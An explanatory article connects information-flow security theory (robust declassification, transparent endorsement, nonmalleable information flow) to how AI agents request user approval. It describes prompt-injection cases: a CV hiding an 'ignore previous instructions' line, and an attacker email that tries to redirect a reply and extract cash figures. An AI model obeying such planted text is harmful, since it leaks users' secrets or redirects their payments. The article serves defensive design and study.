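# Robust declassification and nonmalleable information flow as conditions on what an AI agent asks its user to approve

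## What a user's approval does to a security label

Robust declassification and nonmalleable information flow are conditions from computer security on when a program may make exceptions to its rules about secret and untrusted data. Programming-language researchers developed them in 2001 and 2017. Both concern an attacker who controls part of a program's input and tries to turn a legitimate exception into a leak or a forgery. They have become relevant to AI agents because some agents now label the data they read and ask the user to approve actions that would break a label rule. That approval is an exception of the kind these conditions govern.

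An agent here is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read a mailbox, search a folder, send a message or make a payment. The model proposes a tool call, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. Many agents ask for approval before a risky call. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a survey by Wang and colleagues in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time.

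### Prompt injection

Agents ask for approval largely because of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in data an agent will read so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well do it.

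The weakness arises because a language model receives its instructions and the documents as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. A database can keep commands apart from data, which lets programmers prevent the older attack known as SQL injection. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness in language models, and advises designers to limit what the surrounding system can do. Training and filters help, but vendors still report some successful attacks after their defences, according to *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), which tests agents that operate web browsers.

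In the threat model of *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), the adversary "controls content, not code". The content might be an email body, a web page or a support ticket, and the adversary uses it to try to make the agent call a tool with arguments the adversary has chosen, for instance to redirect a payout to a different account.

### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control (IFC) labels each piece of data according to where it came from, carries the labels through every computation, and checks them before the agent acts. It does not try to recognise malicious text. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about prototypes for the company's own agent products, calls these steps label, propagate and check.

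A label has a confidentiality half, which is *secret* if the attacker may not read the data and *public* otherwise. It also has an integrity half, which is *untrusted* if the attacker may have influenced the data and *trusted* otherwise. The four possible labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound, or join. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this lattice for its agent system, FIDES. Trusted, public data is at the bottom and may flow anywhere. Untrusted, secret data is at the top and may flow only to places with the same label. The two mixed labels lie between, and data with one of them may not flow to a place with the other.

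Allowed flows go upwards. For confidentiality, up means more secret, so a public fact may go into a secret file but a secret may not go into a public one. For integrity, up counterintuitively means less trusted, so trusted data may go into an untrusted document but untrusted data may not go where only trusted data should.

When an agent combines data, the result takes the join of the inputs' labels, so it is secret if any input was secret and untrusted if any input was untrusted. A summary of a private ledger and a stranger's email is therefore both secret and untrusted, even if it looks harmless.

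Working systems often use lists of people as labels instead of words. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and joining two of them keeps only the readers on both lists. An integrity label lists who may have written the data, and joining two of them keeps everyone on either list. Microsoft describes an inbox in which a user, Alex, has one email from Priya with a preview of quarterly sales and another from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but isn't allowed to see them yet. If an agent reads both emails and then writes a reply, the reply's permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco}, which is only Alex. The agent may not send that reply to Marco on its own, so the labels prevent an accidental leak even though no attacker is involved. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply.

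### A supplier, a balance and an attacker

In an example with an attacker, a user at a small company tells an assistant: "Answer the supplier's email and give them the balance we still owe. It's in the finance folder." The supplier has asked for exactly that balance, which is 48,200 euros. The folder also holds figures the supplier should not see, including the company's cash position and what it pays a rival supplier. The inbox also contains a message from an attacker posing as the supplier's accounts department. The attacker gives a new address for correspondence about balances and asks that replies include the cash position "for our credit check".

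| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | trusted | public | the usual default for a user's own instructions |
| The balance owed | trusted | secret | only staff can write to the folder or read it |
| Other figures in the folder | trusted | secret | the same |
| The supplier's email | untrusted | public | an outsider wrote it and knows what is in it |
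| The attacker's message | untrusted | public | the same |
| A reply drafted from all of these | untrusted | secret | the join of the rows above |

The honest supplier's email carries the same label as the attacker's. Four labels can represent only one adversary, so the cautious choice is to treat every outside sender as that adversary. An agent cannot tell from an email's wording whether the sender means well, and IFC is reliable because it doesn't have to guess. Reader lists would distinguish the two outsiders for confidentiality, since the user and the supplier could read the supplier's email, and the user and the attacker could read the attacker's. The reply's label would still allow only the user to read it.

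### Flows through decisions

Copying a secret into an email is an explicit flow. In an implicit flow, a secret affects which steps a program takes, and the result reveals information about the secret. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of the field, gives the example of a small program that sets a public variable to 0 and then changes it to 1 if a secret number is odd. No line copies the secret, but anyone who reads the public variable afterwards learns whether the number was odd.

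The standard remedy is the program-counter (pc) label, which is the label of everything that influenced the decision to reach the current step. Inside the branch that tests the secret number, the pc label is secret, so the rule forbids writing to a public variable. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of an agent that emails the text "rich!" to an outsider if the account balance exceeds some threshold. The text is a constant that contains nothing secret, but the decision to send it depends on the secret balance, so the pc label gives the system grounds to stop the email.

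Run-time checks can miss a leak, however. When the secret number in the first program is even, the program skips the assignment and so triggers no check, but the variable's value of 0 still reveals that the number is even. Sabelfeld and Myers take this as a reason to analyse all paths through a program before it runs. That is hard for an agent, whose sequence of tool calls may not exist until the model produces it.

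An agent's model decides to call a tool based on the conversation so far, so the conversation's label serves as the pc label. Garby and colleagues label a conversation with the join of the labels of all messages sent to the model, and run any code the model returns under that label. Costa and colleagues likewise let a model's response inherit the labels of everything in its prompt, since they cannot in general trace which message had an effect. In the supplier case, once the assistant has opened the inbox and the folder, every tool call it proposes has a pc label of untrusted and secret, including calls unrelated to either email. Long before agents, researchers knew this problem as label creep, in which labels rise as a program runs and seldom come down.

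One way to keep the pc label low is to use two models. In Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, a privileged model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted data directly, while a quarantined model with no access to tools reads that data. In the supplier case, the privileged model would see little beyond the user's request. It would plan to fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the address for the reply, look up the balance and send it, handling the extracted address as a variable whose contents it cannot see. The attacker's text then cannot change the order of steps. But a quarantined model that has read the attacker's message may still return the attacker's address, and the plan will use whatever address comes back. Two leading designs, CaMeL and FIDES, therefore combine the split with labels on the values.

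### Noninterference

The ideal behind all these rules is noninterference: secrets have no effect on public outputs, and untrusted inputs have no effect on trusted ones. For secrets, the test compares two runs of the same program. Write *s₁* ~ *s₂* when two starting states have the same public values and may differ in their secrets, and write ≈ for "the attacker cannot tell these apart". A program *P* then satisfies noninterference if

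*s₁* ~ *s₂* implies *P*(*s₁*) ≈ *P*(*s₂*), for every pair of starting states.

The integrity version changes the untrusted inputs and requires the trusted outputs to stay the same.

The supplier task fails the test. If the balance in the folder changes from 48,200 to 51,900, the email to the supplier changes too, because the task is to report the balance. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, list ordinary programs with the same problem: one that publishes the average of a set of secret salaries, and a login screen that rejects a wrong password and so lets an attacker rule out one guess. For an agent, Costa and colleagues point out, full noninterference would mean banning any tool call with publicly visible effects after any call that may have read a secret. Such a ban would rule out almost all office work.

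Systems allow downgrades, which are deliberate exceptions to the label rules. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) uses the standard terms for the two kinds of downgrade. Declassification relabels secret data so that someone who could not read it before now can, and endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted. A program with even one downgrade no longer has the guarantee of noninterference, and any remaining protection depends on how the program uses the exception.

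### Approval as a downgrade

Labelled agents rely mainly on two rules. Costa and colleagues allow a consequential tool call only if the call and its arguments are trusted, and they allow a call that sends data only if every recipient is permitted to read the data. A user's approval sets aside one or both rules for the approved call, which makes it a downgrade even if the designer of the dialog box did not think of it as one.

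Suppose an agent asks its user to approve "send this balance to that address", where the user typed the address. The balance is trusted and secret, and the recipient is not among its permitted readers. Once the user approves and the message is sent, the recipient can read the balance, so the approval has declassified it. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel can show the user a warning that sending the message "would declassify it" to the users listed in the warning.

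Approving "Pay the account named in this email" changes the other half of the label, integrity. The account number is public, so no secret leaves the company. But the number is also untrusted, and a payment is a consequential action, which under the rule requires trusted arguments. The user's approval is an endorsement, which lets the system treat the number as if the user had entered it, even though a stranger may have chosen it. An attacker who wants to redirect a payout needs this endorsement.

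The software might not change any stored label when the user clicks to approve a call, so the balance in the folder can still be marked secret the next morning. This makes little practical difference, because the recipient has already read the balance and the bank has already moved the money. An attacker can gain as much from the approved call as from a formal relabelling.

A single "yes" can both declassify and endorse. Suppose the assistant has read the whole inbox and asks, "Send the balance of 48,200 euros to this address?" A "yes" declassifies the balance. If the assistant took the address from one of the emails, the "yes" also endorses the address. It also endorses the assistant's decision to ask this particular question, which the dialog does not show and which arose from a conversation containing the attacker's message.

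People who design approval steps worry, with good reason, that users will stop reading. Costa and colleagues mention confirmation fatigue, and Microsoft concedes that constant approval makes users less vigilant. But attentive users have a problem too. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop whose policy permits it to reveal at most four digits of a customer's credit card number per purchase. This exception is sensible, but it doesn't specify who picks the digits. An attacker who can pick them can ask for different ones at each purchase and assemble the whole number, even though each release complies with the policy.

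Cecchetti and colleagues say that an adversary can abuse a declassification by affecting either the data that the program releases or the decision to release it. The attacker in the supplier's inbox can do both. The fake credit check may cause the assistant to put the cash position into the draft next to the balance, and the fake change of address may send an otherwise correct reply to the wrong person. The user asked for a reply to the supplier with a figure from that folder, so the approval request looks much like the one they expected. If the attacker's text can shape which request reaches the user, the user's "yes" may not be a safe exception.

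## 2001 to 2006: robust declassification

Long before AI agents, security researchers studied how attackers could influence declassification, the deliberate release of data that a policy would otherwise keep secret. Their first safeguard was to control who may declassify. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) presents a model that lets users share data with code they distrust, such as a downloaded applet, and still control where that code sends it. Each policy on the data has an owner, and code can relax the policy only with that owner's authority.

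This stops an attacker from declassifying a secret directly, but trusted code with full authority may still declassify it at the attacker's prompting. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) gives the example of a server that holds an old and a new version of some data, with the new version under embargo. The server declassifies the new version if the time on a request falls after the embargo. But the requester supplies that time, so anyone can enter a later one and get the data early. The server had the authority to release the data, so checking its authority would not have caught the problem.

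An attacker can also use an existing release to extract a different secret. A login program has to declassify the result of its password comparison, because even a rejected login reveals a little about the stored password. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) describes an attack that passes an unrelated secret *x* through the login code as if it were a password. The code hashes *x*, compares the result with the hash of a number *y* that the attacker supplies, and declassifies the answer. If *x* is either 2 or 3, the comparison fails in both cases when the attacker sends 0, but when the attacker sends 2 it succeeds only if *x* is 2, so the attacker learns which it is. This is a laundering attack, and many approaches that ignore where data came from accept the program as secure.

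### Comparing an active attacker with a passive one

*Robust declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) proposed a condition that excludes both kinds of abuse. It compares two attackers who can read the same public data. The passive attacker only watches the system run, while the active attacker also changes untrusted parts of it. Declassification is robust if the active attacker learns no more about the secrets than the passive one. The system may still release secrets, but the attacker cannot control whether it does or what it releases.

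A developer who has established robustness only needs to check that the releases are as intended when the attacker does nothing, instead of checking them under every possible attack.

The one-line program *p* := *u* × *s* shows how the comparison works. Here *s* is a trusted secret, *u* is a public number that the attacker can change, and the program declassifies the product into the public variable *p*. Suppose the attacker knows that *s* is either 7 or 9.

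| Value of *u* | *p* if *s* = 7 | *p* if *s* = 9 | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 1 | 7 | 9 | the value of *s* |

If *u* is normally 0, a passive attacker sees 0 whatever the secret is. An active attacker sets *u* to 1 and reads the secret from the output. The program is not robust, because the active attacker learns more than the passive one.

The result would be different if *u* were normally 2. A passive attacker would then see 14 or 18 and could halve it, so an active attacker would gain nothing. Because the result depends on the choice of baseline, the later definition covers every baseline.

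Robustness also does little to limit how much a program may release. A program that declassifies *s* and then multiplies the public copy by *u* is robust, because the attacker learns the whole secret whatever the value of *u*. Someone still has to decide whether *s* should be public. Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies by what a program releases, who controls the release, and where and when it happens. Myers and colleagues place robustness mainly under "who".

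### Programs with holes for the attacker's code

Zdancewic and Myers stated their condition for abstract systems that move from one state to the next, with untrusted code present only during an active attack. Myers and colleagues restated the condition for a small programming language in which the attacker's code is always part of the program, and published a first version in 2004 as *Enforcing Robust Declassification*. They had in mind distributed programs that run partly on untrusted machines.

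The trusted code is a program with holes, marked [•], which the attacker fills with code. The attacker's code may read and write public, untrusted variables, but it may not contain a declassification, since an attacker who could declassify directly would not need to exploit the trusted code. The proofs also cover a wider class of attacks, in which the attacker's code can copy secrets between secret, untrusted variables without the attacker seeing them.

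Let *c* be a program with holes, and write *c*[*a*] for the same program with attack *a* in the holes. Let *M₁* and *M₂* be two starting memories, which may hold different secrets. With ≈ again meaning that the attacker cannot tell two runs apart, *c* is robust if

*c*[*a*](*M₁*) ≈ *c*[*a*](*M₂*) implies *c*[*a′*](*M₁*) ≈ *c*[*a′*](*M₂*), for all *M₁*, *M₂*, *a* and *a′*.

In words, if one attack does not let an attacker distinguish two secrets, no other attack may do so. This condition compares four runs, whereas noninterference compares two. For *p* := *u* × *s*, the table gives the outputs of the four runs. The outputs are equal when *u* = 0 but differ when *u* = 1, so the implication fails.

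The full definition treats endless loops differently on the two sides of the implication. Both runs must finish on the left, while on the right a run that never finishes counts as indistinguishable from any other. Without the first requirement, an incompetent attacker could insert an endless loop and see nothing, and any ordinary release would then look like a gain by comparison.

The definition tries every attack as the baseline because doing nothing can be a poor one. Consider this program, in which *x* is untrusted and *z* is secret:

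*x* := 1; [•]; while *x* > 0 do nothing; if *x* = 0 then *y* := declassify(*z*)

If the attacker does nothing, the program loops forever. A definition that always used this case as its baseline would have no finished runs to compare, so the program would satisfy it. Comparing two active attacks exposes the problem, because an attacker who sets *x* to −1 gets past the loop and sees no release, while one who sets *x* to 0 obtains *z*.

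Nobody can test every attack against every pair of secrets, so Myers and colleagues give typing rules that a compiler can check from the program's text. Most are the ordinary rules for labels, but the important one permits a declassification only if both the data to be released and the pc label are trusted. Myers and colleagues prove that any program that passes the rules is robust.

The compiler accepts the line "if *x* then *y* := declassify(*z*)" if *x* and *z* are both trusted. If *x* is untrusted, the pc label inside the branch is too, and the compiler rejects the line because the attacker could decide whether the release happens. If *z* is untrusted, the compiler rejects the line because the attacker may have caused *z* to hold some other secret.

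An earlier rule of Zdancewic's checked only the pc label. It accepts a program that uses an untrusted flag to choose which of two secrets to store in a variable, then always declassifies the variable. An attacker who controls the flag cannot affect whether the program releases a secret, but can choose which one it releases.

The compiler also rejects a hole inside a branch that depends on a secret, because an attacker with code there would learn something about the secret just from the code running.

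The typing rules are stricter than the definition. Suppose the program is *p* := *u* + *s*. The attacker knows *u* and can subtract it, so the program reveals the same secret whatever the value of *u*, and it satisfies the definition. The compiler still rejects declassification of the sum because the sum depends on untrusted data. The programmer can get the same result by declassifying *s* first and then adding *u*, which makes it clear that the program reveals all of *s*.

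### Endorsement and qualified robustness

Sometimes an outsider ought to influence what a program releases. Myers and colleagues describe a seller of information who has two confidential items, *y* and *y′*, and lets a paying customer choose between them:

[•]; if *x* = 1 then *z* := declassify(*y*) else *z* := declassify(*y′*)

The customer sets *x* in the hole. Suppose *y* is 10 in one starting memory and 11 in another, and *y′* is 20 in both. A customer who sets *x* to 2 sees 20 either way and cannot tell the memories apart, but one who sets *x* to 1 sees 10 or 11 and can. The program therefore violates robustness, although the seller is willing to sell either item.

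If the programmer endorses *x*, the compiler accepts both declassifications. But the new label doesn't change how the program behaves, so the customer's choice still determines the output and the program still doesn't satisfy the original definition. A definition that permits endorsement has to disregard the influence that the programmer meant to allow.

Qualified robustness treats an endorsement as returning an arbitrary value instead of the one the attacker supplied, so each starting memory leads to a set of possible runs. Two such sets are indistinguishable if every finished run in either set has a run in the other that looks the same to the attacker. The rest of the definition stays the same.

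With *x* endorsed, the seller's program can output {10, 20} from the first memory and {11, 20} from the second, whatever the customer does. The sets differ under every attack, so no attack reveals a difference that another hides, and the program passes.

After an endorsement, the attacker may influence a release only through the endorsed value. Myers and colleagues illustrate this with the game Battleship, in which two players hide ships on a grid and take turns firing at squares. Each shot must reveal whether it hit a ship, so the program endorses the opponent's choice of square and then declassifies the result. The opponent can choose any square but cannot tamper with the program to make one shot reveal the rest of the grid.

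Endorsement has its own typing rule, which requires the pc label to be trusted so that the attacker cannot decide whether an endorsement happens. Suppose a program endorses a value into *y* only if an untrusted flag is set, and later declassifies a secret if *y* is true. An attacker who controls the flag decides whether *y* changes, and so may cause the secret to be released. The compiler rejects this program at the endorsement. It accepts untrusted data as the value to be endorsed, since endorsement would otherwise have no purpose.

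Pretending that endorsed values are arbitrary can also hide real leaks, as Myers and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples endorses the remainder of an untrusted number after division by 2. It declassifies a secret if the remainder is greater than 42, then declassifies the same secret if a separate untrusted flag is set. The remainder is always 0 or 1, so the first release never happens. But the definition pretends the endorsed value could be anything, including 43, and so treats the secret as one that the program may release anyway. The second release, which the attacker controls, then appears to add nothing, and qualified robustness accepts the program. The typing rules reject it because the second release depends on an untrusted flag, so the compiler catches a leak that the definition permits.

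### Several parties who distrust each other

All of this assumes a single attacker whose powers everyone agrees on, but in many systems each participant may regard the others as attackers. *Decentralized Robustness* (Chong and Myers, 2006) uses the example of a series of ten sealed-bid auctions between Alice and Bob, run by an auctioneer. Alice's bid is secret until Bob has submitted his, and then the program declassifies it.

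Alice worries that Bob might cause the program to reveal her bid early, so that he could always win with the lowest possible winning bid. She also worries that he might change what is stored in the variable for her bid, so that the program publishes her credit card number or her bid for the next auction. Bob has the same worries about Alice, and both may worry about the auctioneer.

Chong and Myers build on the 1997 model, whose labels are lists of readers and writers. Each list has an owner, and participants who do not recognise the owner's authority may ignore the list, so participants can interpret the same label differently. A system has robustness against all attackers if, from every participant's point of view, it is robust against an attack by any participant.

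For a single declassification, this means that anyone who becomes able to read the data must have had no influence over the data or the decision to release them.

A compiler has trouble checking this directly, because it would have to prove that somebody is not a possible writer. One participant may be able to act on behalf of another, and the compiler may not know all of these arrangements before the program runs. Chong and Myers therefore use an operation called writersToReaders, which turns the list of people who could write the data into a list of people who may read them. With it, the compiler can check an inclusion between sets of readers:

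(readers after the release) ∩ (possible writers) ⊆ (readers before the release).

The compiler makes this check once with the possible writers of the data and once with the possible writers recorded in the pc label. Anyone who could have influenced the release and can read the result must already have been able to read the data, so they gain nothing by interfering.

From Alice's point of view, only she and the auctioneer can read her bid before the release, and everyone can read it afterwards. The possible writers, for both the bid and the pc label, are Alice and the auctioneer. The intersection of the new readers and the possible writers is therefore {Alice, auctioneer}. Both could already read the bid, so the declassification passes. If Bob could alter the counter that controls when each auction proceeds, he would be among the possible writers in the pc label. The intersection would then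 include Bob, who could not read the bid before, and the compiler would reject the declassification.

The rule of Myers and colleagues required trusted data for every declassification, even one that showed the attacker nothing new. Chong and Myers' check is more permissive in this respect because it applies the restriction only to people who gain access. They implemented their rules in Jif, a programming language with security labels.

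The auction needs endorsement as well as declassification. Alice influences her own bid, so Bob would not ordinarily treat it as trusted. He can accept an endorsement because the security of the auction does not depend on what she bids.

### Measuring the attacker's control

Askarov and Myers later found two faults in these definitions. First, under the earlier definitions, a program that never terminates counts as robust even if it releases secrets improperly while it runs. The guarantee is therefore of little use for servers, which are meant to run indefinitely. Second, qualified robustness replaces an endorsed value with an arbitrary one, so its guarantee is about all the values that might occur. That guarantee can weaken when an actual implementation allows only some of them.

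Their alternative starts from what the attacker knows, defined as the set of starting memories consistent with everything the attacker has seen. A smaller set means the attacker knows more. In one example, a program reports whether an untrusted number *u* is greater than a secret *h*. Suppose *h* is 7.

| The attacker sets *u* to | The program reports | The attacker now knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | *h* is at least 0 |
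| 5 | no | *h* is at least 5 |
| 10 | yes | *h* is less than 10 |

Setting *u* to 0 and setting it to 5 produce the same answer, but the attacker learns more from the second. Askarov and Myers define attacker control as the set of attacks that affect the attacker's knowledge in a similar way to a given attack. A large set means the attacker has little influence, since most attacks make no difference. A program is robust if every attack that leads to a release leads to the same release. The definition applies to each release as it happens, so it can be used for a server that never stops.

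The newer definition can also be stricter than the 2006 one. If a program reveals whether *u* is less than *h*, and then reveals *h*, the 2006 definition accepts it because the attacker learns *h* either way, but the newer one rejects it because the attacker controls the first release. If the program reveals *h* first, both definitions accept it, since the attacker then learns nothing more from the comparison.

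Neither approach is meant to guarantee that a release will happen. An attacker may be able to block one by inserting an endless loop before it, and Askarov and Myers accept this as an attack on availability. They treat this differently if the attacker can infer something about a secret from noticing that the program has stalled.

The paper also gives a precise meaning to checked endorsement, in which a program endorses a value only if it passes a test. Jif already had this feature. For example, the embargo server could accept the requester's time after checking that it is in the past. For integrity, the paper's counterpart to attacker knowledge is attacker impact, which describes the attacker's influence over trusted data.

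### No limit on what a program may endorse

Myers and colleagues treat declassification and endorsement as privileged operations that require a trusted pc label, but they require trusted data only for declassification. They acknowledge that the full relation between the two operations was unsettled. Under their rules, the attacker may not influence the decision to endorse, but the endorsed value can be anything, even a secret that the attacker put in place without being able to read it.

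Myers and colleagues' own program for changing a password shows the danger. It takes the old and new passwords as secret, untrusted inputs and endorses both. If the old password is right, the program hashes the new one and declassifies the hash into a public password file. Myers and colleagues assume that checking the old password gives enough assurance about the request. But suppose an attacker with an account on the system can copy someone else's secret into the new password field without seeing it. If the attacker enters the correct old password for their own account, the program publishes a hash of the secret, and the attacker can test guesses against it.

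This is the laundering attack again. The compiler would have refused to declassify the hash because the new password was untrusted, but with the endorsement the program passes the typing rules and satisfies qualified robustness. A checked endorsement would help only if the programmer thought of the right test. In 2017, transparent endorsement added the missing restriction that a program may endorse data only if whoever supplied the data could read it.

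## 2017 to 2026: nonmalleable information flow

Cecchetti and colleagues developed transparent endorsement by studying programs that pass the earlier rules but remain open to attack. Programmers who endorse an outsider's input usually assume, often without saying so, that the outsider chose it without knowing the program's secrets, but these programs violate that assumption.

### A password checker and a sealed-bid auction

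The password checker is a short function that takes a guess from an untrusted user, endorses it, compares it with the stored password and declassifies the yes-or-no answer. The programmer has labelled the guess secret as well as untrusted, which looks sensible.

Suppose faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program calls this function with the stored password as the guess. The comparison succeeds, and the attacker logs in without learning the password.

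The 2006 rules allow every step. The stored password is trusted and secret, and the guess is untrusted and secret, so copying the password into the guess is an ordinary upward flow. The function is trusted code with a trusted pc label, so it may endorse the guess. Both sides of the comparison are then trusted, so the function may declassify the answer.

The auction has two bidders, Alice and Bob, and an auctioneer they both trust. Each bid has a confidentiality label that allows it to be read only with both bidders' consent. Alice submits her bid first. The auctioneer endorses it, which prevents Alice from changing it on her own, and broadcasts it to both bidders, still sealed. Bob then adds 1 to Alice's sealed bid and submits the result as his own. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and declassifies both. Bob wins by 1, whatever Alice bid.

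Real systems allow operations similar to Bob's adding 1 to a number he cannot read. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) mentions a Unix process that may write to a file but not read it, and can still blank out the file's first page. Some encryption schemes, which cryptographers call malleable, also let anyone turn the encrypted form of one number into the encrypted form of a related number. Changing untrusted data as a function of data one cannot read is called mauling, and the name "nonmalleable information flow" comes from the comparison with malleable encryption.

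The earlier rules accept the auction for the same reasons they accept the password checker. They let Bob calculate his sum from Alice's bid because the result is secret and untrusted. The auctioneer's code is trusted, so it may endorse the sum and, once both bids are trusted, declassify them.

The remedy is to make the bids less secret by letting Alice read her own bid and Bob read his. "Alice's bid plus 1" is then still something only Alice may read. The ordinary label rules forbid Bob from storing it in a variable that he can read, so he has to choose a number himself.

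Cecchetti and colleagues find the same fault in a program that Wittbold and Johnson published in 1990. The program picks a random secret bit *x*, shows it to an insider and reads a number *y* from the insider. It then sends an outsider *x* ⊕ (*y* mod 2), where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The outsider does not know *x*, so the output should hide *y*. But someone who wants to leak another secret bit *z* can have *z* ⊕ *x* sent in as *y*, and the program then outputs *x* ⊕ *z* ⊕ *x*, which is *z*. To release that output under robust declassification, the program has to endorse *y*, and the earlier rules don't prevent that endorsement.

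### Transparent endorsement

Cecchetti and colleagues use the term "opaque write" for a case where someone could have written data that they cannot read. An endorsement is transparent if everyone who may have written the data can also read it. Robust declassification sets a minimum level of trust for data a program declassifies, and transparent endorsement limits how secret data can be if a program is to endorse it.

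To compare secrecy with trust, a compiler needs a way to convert one into the other. Cecchetti (2025), in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage*, describes the two operators that do this:

- The *view* of an integrity label is the most secret confidentiality label that everyone who can write the data can still read.
- The *voice* of a confidentiality label is the least trusted integrity label for which everyone who can write the data can also read it.

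With a single attacker, view maps trusted to secret and untrusted to public, and voice maps secret to trusted and public to untrusted.

The same operators work for systems with many participants, where labels refer to principals (people or programs with some authority). Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* that each principal *p* has a confidentiality part, which is the authority needed to learn anything *p* can learn, and an integrity part, which is the authority needed to influence anything *p* can influence. The view turns *p*'s integrity part into *p*'s confidentiality part, as Chong and Myers' writersToReaders did in 2006, and the voice does the reverse.

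### The rules for declassifying and endorsing

Cecchetti and colleagues built these operators into the nonmalleable information flow calculus (NMIFC), a small functional programming language. Its typing rules for downgrades are DECL and ENDORSE. In the table below, *old* and *new* are the data's labels before and after the downgrade, and conf and int are the confidentiality and integrity parts of a label. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to", and ⊔ is the join.

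| Rule | Premise | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DECL | int(*old*) = int(*new*) | keeps the program from endorsing the data in the same step |
| DECL | *pc* ⊑ *new* | keeps untrusted data from deciding whether to declassify, and keeps the decision from revealing a secret |
| DECL | conf(*old*) ⊑ conf(*new*) ⊔ view(int(*old* ⊔ *pc*)) | keeps anyone who may have influenced the data or the decision from gaining access |
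| ENDORSE | conf(*old*) = conf(*new*) | keeps the program from declassifying the data in the same step |
| ENDORSE | *pc* ⊑ *new* | keeps untrusted data from deciding whether to endorse, and keeps the decision from revealing a secret |
| ENDORSE | int(*old*) ⊑ int(*new*) ⊔ voice(conf(*old* ⊔ *pc*)) | keeps the program from endorsing data that its possible writers cannot read |

The premise that uses the view amounts to Chong and Myers' check on readers and writers. The premise that uses the voice is new. When a program endorses data, it removes some people from the list of possible writers, and this premise requires that everyone it removes be able to read the data.

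The *pc* ⊑ *new* premise for ENDORSE is a version of what some authors call robust endorsement, which concerns the attacker's influence over the decision to endorse. The premise with the voice enforces a separate requirement, transparent endorsement.

In the password checker, the guess is untrusted and secret, and the function tries to make it trusted. The voice of secret is trusted, so the premise with the voice becomes

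untrusted ⊑ trusted ⊔ trusted.

The right-hand side is just "trusted", and untrusted data may not flow there. The compiler rejects the endorsement.

Now suppose the programmer labels the guess public, meaning that the guesser can read it. The voice of public is untrusted, and the premise becomes

untrusted ⊑ trusted ⊔ untrusted.

The join on the right is "untrusted", so the premise holds, and the compiler accepts the endorsement as long as the pc label is public and trusted. Code that passes the stored password in as the guess would copy a secret into a public variable, so it now fails an ordinary label check, and the guesser has to know the right password to supply it.

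Cecchetti and colleagues implemented the rules in Flame, a library for the programming language Haskell, and adapted a small web application for shared memos. Its password check labels each login attempt with the authority of the client who sent it, so the client can read the guess and the server may endorse it without the guess having to be readable by everyone. They also wrote both versions of the auction in Flame. The compiler rejected the version Bob can exploit and accepted the repaired one.

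With a public, trusted pc label and a single attacker, the rules give these results:

| Data | Can the program declassify it? | Can the program endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| trusted and secret | yes | it is already trusted |
| untrusted and public | it is already public | yes |
| untrusted and secret | no | no |

The last row is the main change from 2006, when a program could endorse such data and then declassify it. In NMIFC, each step requires the other to have happened already, so the program can take neither. Cecchetti calls a label *compromised* if someone who cannot read the data could have written it.

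Cecchetti and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that if two runs of a well-typed program differ only in inputs that are both secret and untrusted, then everything public and everything trusted is the same in both runs. Noninterference therefore holds in full for these inputs, even in a program with many downgrades. Cecchetti and colleagues also prove that code running under a secret or untrusted pc label cannot usefully downgrade anything and satisfies noninterference.

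### Joining the two conditions

Robust declassification and transparent endorsement are hard to state for a program that both declassifies and endorses. An endorsed value is supposed to influence later releases, as with the seller of information, but robust declassification alone forbids this. Cecchetti and colleagues can therefore guarantee robust declassification on its own only for programs without endorsements, and transparent endorsement on its own only for programs without declassifications.

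Nonmalleable information flow (NMIF) avoids this problem by limiting which runs it compares. If two attacks have led to the same trusted data so far, including the same endorsed values, they must have the same influence over the next declassification. Likewise, if two secrets have led to the same public data so far, they must have the same influence over the next endorsement. At the password checker, two attackers who both enter "apple" must get the same answer, whatever other untrusted data they change. Qualified robustness instead replaces every endorsed value with an arbitrary one.

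Theorem 6 states that every program that passes NMIFC's typing rules satisfies NMIF, with no limit on how it mixes declassifications and endorsements.

### Why a violation takes four runs to show

Transparent endorsement compares four runs, as robust declassification does, but swaps the roles of the secret and the attack. Let *tᵢⱼ* be the run with secret *vᵢ* and attack *wⱼ*. Leaving aside some special cases, transparent endorsement requires that if *t₁₁* and *t₁₂* look the same in their trusted data, then so do *t₂₁* and *t₂₂*.

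The faulty auction violates transparent endorsement. Here the secrets are two possible bids by Alice, and the attacks are two strategies of Bob's. The table gives the bid that the auctioneer endorses for Bob.

| Alice's bid | Bob bids 101 | Bob bids Alice's bid plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 101 |
| 200 | 101 | 201 |

Bob's two strategies have the same effect when Alice bids 100 but different effects when she bids 200. Alice's secret bid has therefore changed what Bob can do to the trusted data, which transparent endorsement forbids.

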